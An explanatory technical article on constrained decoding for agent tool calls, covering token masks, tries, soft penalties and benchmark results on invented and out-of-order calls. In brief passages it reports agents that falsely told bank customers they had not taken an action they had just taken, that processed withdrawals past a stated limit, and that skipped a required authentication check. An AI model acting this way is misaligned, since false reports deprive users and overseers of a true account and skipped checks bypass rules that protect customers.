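# Constrained decoding for valid tool calls and action plans in language-model agents

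## What are tool calls, and what is constrained decoding?

Constrained decoding checks the possible next pieces of text at every step as a language model writes, and rules out or makes less likely those that would break a given rule. It is used in language-model agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks by writing instructions to other software. These instructions, known as tool calls, are text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its arguments, for a program to execute. A tool, also called a function or an API (application programming interface), might search for flights, look up a bank balance or send an email. The model writes tool calls the same way it writes any other text, so it can write one that no program can execute, or one that a program executes with the wrong result.

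### Tokens and decoding

A language model produces text in tokens, which are strings of characters of varying length. One token may hold the whole word "true", another only "tru", and another a pair of closing brackets, in an example from Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*. The full set of tokens, the vocabulary, has tens of thousands of entries in a modern model. Given the text so far, the model assigns each entry a probability of coming next. A separate procedure then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until a special end token appears or the text reaches a length limit. This procedure is decoding. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

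$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which are usually adjusted first. A "temperature" setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter, top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each of them, and retains the highest-scoring ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual score as the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Each additional token lowers that sum, so many implementations divide it by a power of the text's length to avoid favoring short texts.

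The choice between greedy decoding and beam search can change which tool an agent calls. Suppose a flight-booking agent is writing the name of its next tool, and the model gives the token `Get` a probability of 0.6 and `Find` 0.4. After `Get`, the most probable continuation is `PayInfo`, at 0.3. After `Find`, it is `Flight`, at 0.9. Greedy decoding takes `Get` and produces `GetPayInfo`, with a total probability of 0.18. A beam search that keeps two partial texts also follows `Find`, so it finds `FindFlight`, at 0.36. Beam search can still miss the most probable text, because it drops everything outside the beam. But *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, reports that beam search consistently finds more probable texts than greedy decoding does.

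Greedy decoding and beam search always produce the same output for the same input, a property that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends where consistency is critical. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), beam search is no longer used for chat and creative writing because it performs poorly on open-ended text. It works better in tasks such as translation, where output length is fairly predictable. A plan of tool calls is arguably closer to translation than to conversation in this respect.

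### How a program executes a tool call

In the format that Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide for developers, shows for one model, a call to a tool that looks up a city's airports would read:

```
{"name": "GetAirports", "arguments": {"city": "Chicago"}}
```

The model writes a marker before this text and another after it, so that the surrounding program can find the call. The text itself is JSON, a common format for structured data. At this point the call is only a request, and no function has run. The program reads the JSON, looks up the name in its own table of functions, runs the matching function with the given arguments and appends the result to the conversation. The model then continues from the longer text and may write another call.

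An invented tool name first causes trouble when the program looks it up. In the sample code of OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a name outside the table raises an "Unknown function" error. The sample code in Qwen's *Function Calling* documentation doesn't check for unlisted names, so the lookup returns nothing and the program would crash on the next operation. Both examples are teaching material, and a production system would presumably handle the error and let the model try again.

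### Four ways a call can fail

Many requests need several calls. A plan is a sequence of tool calls meant to fulfil one request, and Roy, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *FLAP*, a study of planning by customer-service agents, use the booking of a flight as their example. The plan has six calls:

`GetAirports` → `FindFlight` → `Confirm` → `CreateTrip` → `GetPayInfo` → `OrderTrip`

The first call turns city names into airport codes, and the second uses a code to search for flights. The agent then asks the user to confirm, creates the trip, collects payment details and places the order. Suppose a user wants to fly from New York to Chicago and `GetAirports` has already run, so the next call should be `FindFlight`. The table gives four ways this call can go wrong. All but the malformed argument are based on candidates that Roy and colleagues show at this point in the plan.

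| Failure | What the model writes next | What a program needs in order to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does not exist | `Create` | The list of tool names |
| An argument is malformed | `FindFlight` with `{"airport": ORD}`, without quotation marks around the code | The format and the tool's argument definitions |
| A real tool comes too early | `OrderTrip` | The earlier calls, and the rules on what must precede what |
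| A valid call is wrong for the request | `FindRentalCar` | An understanding of what the user wants |

A decoder can detect the first two failures from the text and the list of tools alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Constraint Violations* (Wang, Jean and colleagues, 2023) defines four tests for this. The call must parse as a well-formed expression, its function must be valid, its argument names must be valid, and each pairing of function and argument must be valid. The last test catches a real argument name attached to the wrong tool. A single mistyped character in a function name makes a call fail. In one of the paper's examples, the model GPT-NeoX responded to a request about wrecks to avoid on the interstate with a call to `GET_INFO_WRECKS`, when the real function was `GET_INFO_TRAFFIC`. A call that uses a tool or argument name not in the agent's list is a hallucinated tool call.

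`OrderTrip` is an out-of-order call because the tool exists but the calls it depends on have not yet happened. If the list of tools declares their inputs and outputs, a program can work out some of these dependencies, such as that `FindFlight` needs an airport code, which `GetAirports` supplies. Roy and colleagues use this method to derive a dependency graph, which shows which tools must be called before others. A business rule, such as asking for confirmation before placing an order, may not appear in the inputs and outputs, in which case a developer has to state it separately.

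The fourth failure is a call that is well formed and comes in a permitted order but is wrong for the task. A list of tools can't reveal it. Suppose a user asks for a flight and the model calls `FindRentalCar`. The tool exists, its arguments can be well formed, and the order of calls allows it at this point, so the program will run it without an error and return a list of cars. A call to `FindFlight` with the wrong airport code will also run without an error.

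### The token mask

Constrained decoding in its strictest form acts between the model's probabilities and the choice of a token. At each step a program works out which tokens may come next, gives all the others a probability of zero, and scales up the remainder so that they again add up to one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode*, write this as follows, where $V_s$ is the set of tokens permitted at the current point:

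$$\tilde P(x_t=a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P(x_t=a\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_{a'\in V_s}P(x_t=a'\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})} & \text{if } a\in V_s\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The token mask is the list of permitted tokens, which the program recomputes at each step. In the flight-search example, the field for the number of adult passengers takes a whole number, so the mask permits only digits and the comma that ends the field. Programs compute such masks with data structures like tries (trees of permitted names) and finite-state machines (which track what may be written next). *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) uses an equivalent method that adds zero to the model's raw score for each permitted token and minus infinity to the rest, before the scores become probabilities.

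A token is valid if the text, with that token added, can still be completed into a valid output. Bhat and colleagues call a checker sound if it allows only valid tokens, and complete if it allows all of them. An unsound checker allows invalid calls, and an incomplete one blocks valid calls. Earlier work they cite found both errors in fast implementations, so they proved one checker correct in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

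The table shows one step with a vocabulary of five tokens. The agent has written `{"name": "Find`, and two tools in its list, `FindFlight` and `FindRentalCar`, have names that begin that way. The probabilities in the second column are invented. The last two columns are for soft constraints, which are explained below.

| Next token | Model's probability | After the mask | Score with a penalty of 0.05 | Score with a penalty of 0.2 |
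|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Tickets` | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| `Flight` | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| `Trip` | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| `RentalCar` | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| `Seat` | 0.05 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.15 |

Without a constraint, greedy decoding would write `FindTickets`, a hallucinated tool call. The mask leaves `Flight` and `RentalCar`, whose probabilities sum to 0.40, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. Greedy decoding now writes `FindFlight`. Sampling would still write `FindRentalCar` one time in four, up from one in ten. `FindFlight` remains three times as likely as `FindRentalCar` because the mask carries no information about which permitted tool suits the request.

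*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the guarantee of constrained decoding as covering what the decoder can emit, but not whether the output is semantically correct or whether generation finishes. Within those limits, constrained decoding can be very effective. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) applied masks to code that calls web services and eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments.

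Masking one step at a time also gives a different distribution from sampling whole texts from the model and discarding the invalid ones, as *Attention Meets Reachability* points out. In the earlier example of `Get` and `Find`, suppose `GetPayInfo` and `FindFlight` are the only permitted names. Both first tokens pass the mask, so `Get` keeps its probability of 0.6 and `Find` its 0.4. Each then has only one permitted continuation, which receives a probability of one, so masked sampling writes `GetPayInfo` 60% of the time. In the model's own distribution, `GetPayInfo` had a probability of 0.18 and `FindFlight` 0.36, so discarding invalid texts would produce `GetPayInfo` only a third of the time. Masking produces it too often because its first token is likely and the low probability of its continuation no longer counts. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how probable a valid ending is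 after each candidate token, which a single-step mask does not provide.

### Hard and soft constraints

A mask is a hard constraint, a rule that makes a violation impossible to write. A soft constraint lowers the score of a violation without excluding it. In the notation of Roy and colleagues, the decoder chooses the next token by a modified score

$$P'(y_t\mid x)=P(y_t\mid x)+H(y_t\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $H$ measures how well a candidate token $y_t$ satisfies the constraints. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, use a simple version that connects the two kinds: every disallowed token loses a fixed penalty, and an infinite penalty amounts to a hard mask.

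The last two columns of the table apply such a penalty. At 0.05, `Tickets` still has the highest score, so the agent calls a tool that does not exist. At 0.2, `Flight` has the highest score. The ranking changes at 0.10, the gap between the two tokens' original probabilities, and that gap will be different at the next step. The best penalty also varies between models. When Yao and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 1 on multiple-choice questions, a small Llama model did best at around 0.4, while a small Gemma model improved most at 1.0. A penalty of 1.0 is in effect a hard constraint, because no probability exceeds 1 and every disallowed token therefore scores zero or less.

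Soft constraints have little advantage for tool names and formats, because a name is either in the list or not. Zhang and colleagues similarly contrast the hard rules of tool syntax with the soft rules of natural language. Soft scores are useful where the answer is a matter of degree, such as how closely a proposed step matches the user's request. They can also help when the rule itself is wrong. If a developer forgets to list a tool, a hard constraint prevents the model from writing the correct call, while a soft one still allows it if the call's probability is high enough.

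The alternatives to constrained decoding are to describe the rules in the prompt, train the model on correct calls, or check each call after the model writes it. Prompting and training make errors less likely but do not rule them out. A check can stop a bad call from running, but the agent must then write a new one.

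## How often do agents call tools that do not exist, or call them too early?

Leading models now seldom invent tool names, but small and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) still do in some settings. Calling tools too early is a bigger problem in several tests, but it almost never happens in others that state the required order clearly. Published error rates range from zero to more than 60%, largely because researchers measure different things. Some count errors per call and others per task, and "hallucination" can mean anything from an invented tool name to a missing file.

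### Early measurements

Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, 1,600 requests about everyday matters such as alarms, music and directions, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In 9.8% of its outputs, the model used a function that did not exist. It used an invalid argument name in 3.0% and paired a function with an argument that did not belong to it in 12.1%. Only 0.6% of outputs failed to parse. Adding these four rates would count some outputs twice, because an invented function also makes its pairings invalid.

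Invented functions were more common in nested requests, where one call supplies an argument for another, than in simple requests (12.8% against 7.6%). The model tended to skip the inner call and put its information in made-up arguments. For example, when asked to set a daily 6pm reminder to feed Sparky, it put "6pm" into an argument named `AMOUNT`, which the reminder function does not have, instead of calling a function for recurring times.

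The rate of invented functions depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. In one case the examples did not include `GET_ALARM`, and the model wrote `SHOW_ALARMS`, a reasonable guess at a function that did not exist. When the examples showed every function at least once, the rate rose to 14.8%. Choosing examples similar to the request lowered it to 3.5% with a small pool of examples and 1.2% with the largest. Even then, only about half of the outputs matched the correct call exactly. A constrained decoder, which the next section describes, removed all four kinds of violation.

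GPT-NeoX dates from 2022 and had no special training in tool use, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest. But stronger models of the time made similar mistakes. In *ToolTalk* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes called a tool before the user had supplied the necessary information, and made up plausible values for what was missing. *ToolScan* (2024) includes invented function and argument names among its seven error types.

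### What counts as a hallucinated call

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), divide tool hallucinations into errors of selection and errors of usage. Each has two subtypes:

| Type | Subtype | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Type | A tool that does not exist, or a real tool unrelated to the task |
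| Selection | Timing | Chiefly a repeat of an earlier call with the same inputs and outputs |
| Usage | Format | Invalid JSON, wrong argument names, missing required arguments or values of the wrong data type |
| Usage | Content | Argument values that the model made up |

Xu and colleagues' definition of a hallucinated tool call is broader than the one used here and would include the earlier example of calling `FindRentalCar` for a user who wants a flight. Their timing category mostly covers repeated calls rather than out-of-order ones, although the model that judged the calls was also told to look for premature ones.

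The broad definition produces high rates. The average share of hallucinated calls per task was 63.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 17.9% for GPT-4o mini and 8.3% for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, reached 50.8% even after extra training on tool calls. But 610 of the 958 test tasks had no solution, because the researchers had removed necessary information or replaced the right tools with irrelevant ones. An agent does well on those tasks by declining to make a call, so the test partly measures caution. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge whether a tool was relevant and whether an argument had a basis in the request. Its verdicts were 92.7% accurate when people checked them, but the calls it judged included its own.

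Newer work has not settled on a narrower definition. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) still counts calls to both unavailable and unsuitable tools as hallucinations. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) extend the term to any call that relies on something missing from the agent's working environment. Of the 120,801 coding-agent actions they examined, 9,595 (7.9%) were hallucinated. Over 85% of these involved missing files, software modules and similar mistakes, which a decoder could not detect from a list of tools.

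Calls that broke a tool's own format made up 12.7% of the hallucinations, or about 1% of all actions. They occurred in 101 of the 4,398 runs, an average of twelve per affected run. This suggests that a few agents repeated the same kind of mistake many times.

### Results under explicit constraints

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can solve problems while obeying several stated rules at once. The benchmark, published in March, has 200 tasks and 12 types of constraint, with an average of seven types per task. Some constraints concern the tools, such as which names and arguments are available. Others limit the number of calls, require certain calls to run in parallel, or set the length and content of the final answer. A sequential dependency requires the agent to call one tool before another. In one task, the agent must call `philosopher_concept_identifier` before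 `historical_figure_info`, and may call it only once.

A program checks each step against the log of earlier calls. If a call breaks a sequential dependency, the program rejects it and sends the agent feedback on which tools must come first. A language model wrote the checking code, and human reviewers corrected it for 27% of the tasks. There are two scores because the agent can respond to the feedback. The lenient score accepts a solution if the agent corrected every violation, while the strict score accepts only solutions with no violations. The table gives both scores for models in "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before acting.

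| Model | Solved, corrections allowed | Solved with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.2% | 14.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.3% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.0% | 9.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3% | 7.7% |

Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.8%. GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints than Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude corrected 65.4% of its violations after feedback, the highest share of any model. o3 corrected 18.6%.

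The most frequent violations behind these low scores involved limits on calls and the required content of the final answer, so the scores do not mean that the models usually invented tools or called them in the wrong order. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for eventually finishing a task by trial and error, so they do little to limit how many calls they make. Invented tools, invented arguments and missing arguments were less common. The benchmark provides limited evidence on order because only half of its tasks could include a sequential dependency, and each of those had an even chance of receiving one.

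### Invented names in recent models

Agents now rarely invent tool names when they receive a proper list of tools. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 104 tasks that drew on 250 tools, with more than 100 irrelevant tools added to each task as distractions. Between 96.0% and 100% of each model's calls named a real tool. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both reached 100%, while small models such as Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rates.

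At an error rate of 4% per call, about a third of ten-call plans would contain at least one invented name if the errors were independent. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that, for most models, tool-call errors, including wrong names, were associated with lower success on long tasks.

In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) tried to provoke such errors in ten models, with 60 prompts per model in each of two settings. In the first, the models called tools through an interface that supplies each tool's format and is meant to enforce it. They invented only three tools in 600 attempts, all from Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. A strict token mask on tool names would have made these errors impossible, so the interface presumably did not apply one to these two models. In the second setting, the prompt described the tools and the models wrote JSON as ordinary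 text, and the number of invented tools rose to 34.

Claude Opus 4.8 made eight errors in the JSON setting, all of them argument values of the wrong type. With the enforced format it made no errors, but it also made no call at all in 70% of cases. Among open-weight models, larger size did little to prevent errors. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, still invented tools such as `wipe_disk` when it wrote plain JSON. But Xu and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion, though they defined hallucination more broadly.

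Developers can reduce the problem in weaker models without changing the decoder. In *ToolRLA* (2026), about 8% of a model's tool calls named nonexistent tools after initial training. The rate fell below 1% after further training, in a system that listed the valid names at every step and returned an error message for any other name.

### Are names or order the bigger problem?

For leading models, the available data point to order. *MCP-Bench* allows the most direct comparison because it scored the same models on both:

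| Model | Calls that named a real tool | Dependency awareness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.7% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.1% | 0.22 |

The second column is a rating by another model, o4-mini, of how well the agent respected dependencies between tools, so GPT-5's 0.65 does not mean that 35% of its calls came too early. Still, the models almost never invented tool names, while their handling of dependencies was mediocre and varied widely.

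Many order errors are also omissions. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose agent must check the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker to collect an item. The agent can break this rule by checking too late or by never checking. In *PRISM* (2026), which evaluated 35 business agents, most of the failures that emerged in production were skipped tool calls, broken rules, reordered steps and jumps to the end of a procedure. One agent, for example, continued without the required authentication check.

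*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested six agents on customer-management software and distinguished missing calls from calls made in the wrong order. Every agent failed more often by omitting a required call or making it too few times than by making calls in the wrong order. But 529 of the 555 tasks required particular calls and only 164 had a rule about order, which may account for much of the difference.

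Agents can avoid calling tools too early when the rules are clear. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models as agents in a simulated bank, with rules such as verifying a customer's identity before disclosing information. When the agents chose their own calls and had the bank's manual in the prompt, they broke no ordering rule in 144 relevant conversations. When they had to search for the rules, they broke an ordering rule in one in five of the 144 conversations. They had much more trouble with dates, and often processed loan withdrawals after the 14-day limit.

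Huyut counted violations from the record of executed actions. This mattered because in 26% of violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action it had just taken.

Training can also introduce early calls. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) examined premature calls, where an agent asked the user a question and, in the same turn, made a call that depended on the answer. The original model did this in four of 800 simulated customer-service conversations. After one kind of further training, 87.8% of the turns that combined a question with a call included a premature call. When the training also included customer-service tasks, the reviewers found no premature calls.

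## How does a decoder keep the model to tools that exist?

The decoder stores the permitted tool names as a tree of tokens. While the model is writing a name, the decoder masks every token that would not continue a permitted name. Once the name is complete, the decoder applies that tool's own rules to the arguments. The model therefore cannot invent a tool name, provided that the list of tools is right and the masking software works correctly. Constrained decoding also raised the share of fully correct calls in the experiments below, but the gain ranged from about one percentage point to more than thirty.

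### From a list of names to a mask

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a program splits each tool name into tokens, using the model's own tokenizer (the component that converts text into tokens).
2. The program inserts the names into a trie one at a time. Each name follows the existing path for as long as it matches and then adds a new branch.
3. While the model writes, the program watches for a sign that a call has begun, such as a special token or the text `{"name": "`.
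4. From that point the program keeps track of the current position in the trie and permits only the tokens on the branches that lead onward from it.
5. When the name is complete, the program applies the rules for that tool's arguments until the call ends. The model can then write freely again.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Syntax Error-Free and Generalizable Tool Use for LLMs via Finite-State Decoding*, illustrate the trie with an agent that has mathematical tools. Three of them, `exp`, `exp10` and `expand`, begin with the same token:

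```
start ── exp ──┬── (            calls exp
               ├── 10 ─── (     calls exp10
               └── and ── (     calls expand
```

Suppose the model has written `exp` and its most probable next token is `onent`, which would produce `exponent`, a tool that doesn't exist. No tool name continues `exp` with that token, so the decoder sets its probability to zero. The model must choose between `(`, `10` and `and`, the tokens that can follow `exp` in a valid call.

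The opening bracket marks the end of the name, which is necessary because `exp` is both a complete name and the beginning of two others. If the program ended the name as soon as it matched `exp`, the model could never call `exp10`. In a JSON call, the closing quotation mark marks the end of the name.

The trie also requires every tool to have a different name. If two tools share a name, Zhang and colleagues suggest rewriting the names with more detail, which can also help the model choose between them.

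### Why token boundaries matter

A model can often write the same name with different tokens. It might write `expand` as a single token, as `exp` followed by `and`, or as `ex` followed by `pand`. A trie built from only one of these splits blocks the others. If the trie contains only `exp` followed by `and`, the mask removes the single token `expand` even when the model gives it most of the probability, and the model may end up calling a different tool. That call will still be valid, but the checker is incomplete in the sense defined earlier, because it blocks tokens that lead to valid calls. The decoder in *Measuring and Mitigating Constraint Violations* avoids this problem by searching for every token sequence that spells a permitted name.

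The split can also depend on the preceding text. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, give the example of a function called `willReact`. CodeLlama-7B splits it into three tokens, but the first token differs depending on whether the name stands alone or follows `reaction.` in a line of code, probably because this tokenizer adds a space at the start of a text. A trie built from the isolated name would therefore start with the wrong token. Chen and colleagues tokenize the whole expression and the part before the last dot, then remove the tokens the two have in common.

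A single token can contain the end of a name and the start of whatever follows. For instance, Java code often contains `())`, which some models write as one token. A program that checks tokens only against names would block this token even where it is correct.

### ToolDec

Zhang, Chen and colleagues built ToolDec and later retitled their paper *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode*. ToolDec combines the trie and the argument rules in one finite-state machine, written as $(S, V, g, s_0, R)$. $S$ is the set of states, $V$ is the model's vocabulary, $s_0$ is the starting state and $R$ is the set of states in which the text may end. The function $g$ maps a state and a token to the next state. The mask excludes any token for which $g$ has no value in the current state.

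A program builds the machine from the name and argument types in each tool's documentation. For an argument that must be a whole number, it attaches a small machine that accepts only whole numbers. If a tool takes several arguments, the program chains their machines together after the last token of the name. A developer can add a tool by supplying its name and argument types, without training the model further.

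The machine starts in "text mode", in which the model can write anything. A special token switches it to "tool mode" at the root of the trie. The table shows ToolDec answering a question about the area of a square with sides of length 5, using the tools `add`, `exp`, `square` and `sqrt`.

| Text so far | Permitted next tokens | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| Its area is | Whole vocabulary | The special token that opens a call |
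| (start of the call) | `add`, `exp`, `sq` | `sq` |
| `sq` | `uare`, `rt` | `uare` |
| `square` | `(` | `(` |
| `square(` | `+`, `-`, `1` to `9` | `5` |
| `square(5` | `0` to `9`, `)` | `)` |
| `square(5)` | Whole vocabulary | |

At the third step the model could also have chosen `rt` and taken a square root, since both names are on the list. The fifth step has a small error. It doesn't let the number begin with 0, so the mask would block `square(0)`, which is a valid call. This is only an illustration, but the mistake is easy to make when writing such rules by hand.

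Some agents use ReAct, a format in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and don't use a special token to open a call. For these agents, ToolDec enters the trie after the text `Action:`.

#### Results with known tools

Zhang and colleagues first added ToolDec to ToolLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in tool use. They tested it on two difficult sets of tasks from ToolEval, a benchmark that covers more than 10,000 public web services. Tasks needed an average of 6.8 tools in the first set and 8.2 in the second. Each cell below gives the result for the first set, then the second.

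| System | Tasks with a tool error | Pass rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8% / 7% | 39% / 29% | – |
| ToolLLM | 39% / 47% | 32% / 18% | 44% / 44% |
| ToolLLM with name correction | 19% / 23% | 38% / 23% | 48% / 49% |
| ToolLLM with ToolDec | 0% / 0% | 42% / 34% | 55% / 60% |

ToolLLM's most common error was inventing tool names. In one case it left out the first word of `search_gifs_from_humor_jokes_and_memes`, and the call failed. When the decoder used a mask that made it start with the first token of a listed name, it wrote this name in full.

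The name-correction system waited until the model had written an invented name, then replaced it with a real name that had a similar ending. This removed about half of the errors but often selected the wrong tool. A mask has an advantage because the model still chooses among the real names as it writes, whereas the correction program works only from the faulty name.

The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the model reached an answer within five steps, whether or not the answer was right. For the win rate, another language model compared each answer with one from ChatGPT. Even with no tool errors, ToolLLM failed to reach an answer in more than half of the tasks.

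The second experiment used ToolkenGPT, which represents each tool as a single special token. ToolkenGPT cannot invent a tool name, but it can write bad arguments, such as `multiply(40, pi)` when the tool accepts only numerals. On 68 mathematics problems, its tool error rate was 27.9%. ToolDec reduced this to zero by masking everything except numbers, and accuracy rose from 10.3% to 13.2%, or from seven correct answers to nine. A version of ToolkenGPT that went back and tried another token after each failed call solved ten, but took longer.

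#### Tools the model has not seen

Because the trie contains every permitted name, a model can call tools that appear neither in its training nor in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested this on RestBench, using 55 functions of a film database. Without documentation in the prompt, an agent using ToolDec found the correct sequence of calls in 23% of tasks. The same agent with documentation and ordinary decoding found it in 15%, using a prompt more than twice as long.

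ToolDec and ToolkenGPT were trained on four mathematical tools and tested on problems that needed nine others. ToolDec was about eight times as accurate, but the comparison heavily favors it because ToolkenGPT needs a trained token for each new tool. In a test with 234 tools for looking up facts, ToolDec's accuracy held steady even though its training had covered only 30 of them. These tools had descriptive names, such as `number_of_children`, which give the model much more information about a tool's purpose than a name like `query_v2` would.

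*FARS*, an anonymous submission to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses the same idea. When a user asked for an emergency room in New York, the model Vicuna-33B called `LocalSearch`, which did not exist. With a trie, it called the real tool, `Search.Local`, and chose "hospital" from the permitted types of place. On SNIPS, a set of single requests on topics such as music and weather, the model picked the right tool 3% of the time without a constraint and 94% with one. The 3% is unsurprising because the prompt did not list the tools. When the prompt included tool descriptions and relevant examples, accuracy was 91% without the constraint and 97% with it.

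*FARS* also handles arguments that have no fixed list of values, such as the text of a question. Its trie contains "holes", in which the model writes freely between a token that opens the hole and one that closes it. Arguments can come in any order, and a trie with every possible order would be enormous, so the program adds branches only as the model needs them. The constrained model still did worst on arguments. Without examples in the prompt, it supplied all the expected arguments correctly in only 49% of cases.

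### Linking arguments to their tools

The API-aware decoder of Wang, Jean and colleagues, also from 2023, uses a table of each function's arguments. Once the model has written a function name, the mask permits only that function's arguments. The decoder also makes the model close its brackets. In the experiments with GPT-NeoX described earlier, the decoder eliminated all four kinds of violation, but the share of calls that exactly matched the correct answer rose only from 22.9% to 24.2%. In many cases, the model called a real function that was wrong for the request instead of an invented one.

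Choosing prompt examples similar to each request helped far more. When Wang, Jean and colleagues did this, exact matches rose to 37.7%. Also adding the constraint removed the remaining violations but did not change the exact-match rate.

### FANTASE

*FANTAstic SEquences and Where to Find Them* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents FANTASE, a system that constrains what the model writes and then uses a much smaller model to choose among several finished calls.

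#### Tracking the state of a call

FANTASE takes five kinds of information from the documentation: the packages (groups of related functions), the functions in each package, each function's required arguments, its optional arguments and any fixed list of values for an argument. It then uses punctuation to work out which of these applies. Consider this call, for a user who wants a moderately priced burger restaurant:

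```
Restaurants_1.FindRestaurants(city="Mountain View", cuisine="American", price_range="moderate")
```

The dot marks the end of the package name, so the program looks up the functions in `Restaurants_1` and builds the mask from them. At the opening bracket, the program looks up the arguments of `FindRestaurants`. After each equals sign, it checks whether the documentation lists permitted values. If it does, the model must choose one of them. Otherwise, the model writes freely. A comma returns the program to the list of arguments.

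When the model writes a closing bracket, the program checks that all required arguments are present. If one is missing, the program replaces the bracket with a comma and the model has to continue. This ensures that a required argument such as `city` appears in the call, but if the user never mentioned a city, the model has to make one up.

Where the trie has only one branch, FANTASE adds the next token without running the model at all, which saves time.

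#### Choosing between candidates

The second part came from a test of beam search on 100 conversations, using an Alpaca model without constraints. The correct call was among the ten most probable candidates in 73% of cases but ranked first in only 41%. In the restaurant example, it ranked fifth. The four candidates above it all left out an argument, and one also gave the cuisine as "Burgers", which was not on the list.

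Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues judged that enforcing the documentation would be enough to fix 42% of the errors in the top-ranked calls. Another 29% required a better understanding of the conversation, and the remaining 29% required both.

To supply some of that understanding, FANTASE uses RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, trained to score finished calls. The training data were candidates that the larger model had written for conversations with known answers, each scored by how well it matched the answer. At run time, beam search produces several candidates, the small model scores each one using the conversation and the documentation, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

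The main experiments used a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca model with a beam size of four. DSTC8 and API-Bank are collections of conversations between users and assistants, with 490 and 399 test cases respectively. A call counts as correct only if it matches the expected call exactly, except for the order of its arguments.

| Method | DSTC8 | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 37.6% | 24.1% |
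| Beam search | 40.5% | 24.3% |
| Greedy decoding with constraints | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Beam search with constraints | 44.2% | 62.7% or 58.7% |
| Beam search with reranking | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Beam search with constraints and reranking | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 without constraints | 51.3% | 63.7% |

One cell has two values because the paper's main table gives 62.7% and another table gives 58.7%. The 58.7% figure matches the improvement stated in the text. Reranking added either two or six points to the constrained result on API-Bank, depending on which value is right.

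The constraints helped much more on API-Bank, where the prompts contained no worked examples, presumably because the mask supplied the format that examples would have shown. On DSTC8, each prompt had two examples, and reranking alone helped more than constraints alone. However, reranking requires conversations with known answers, while the constraints require only documentation. A developer who has such conversations could also train the main model on them. With this training and constrained beam search, Alpaca models with 7 billion parameters reached 62.8% on DSTC8 and 67.2% on API-Bank, the best results in the study.

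FANTASE also tests the claim that names alone can replace documentation. When Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues removed the documentation from the prompts, constrained beam search lost less than two points on DSTC8, where the prompts still had examples, but fell from 58.7% to 23.1% on API-Bank. The API-Bank result suggests that a trie doesn't supply all the information the model gets from documentation.

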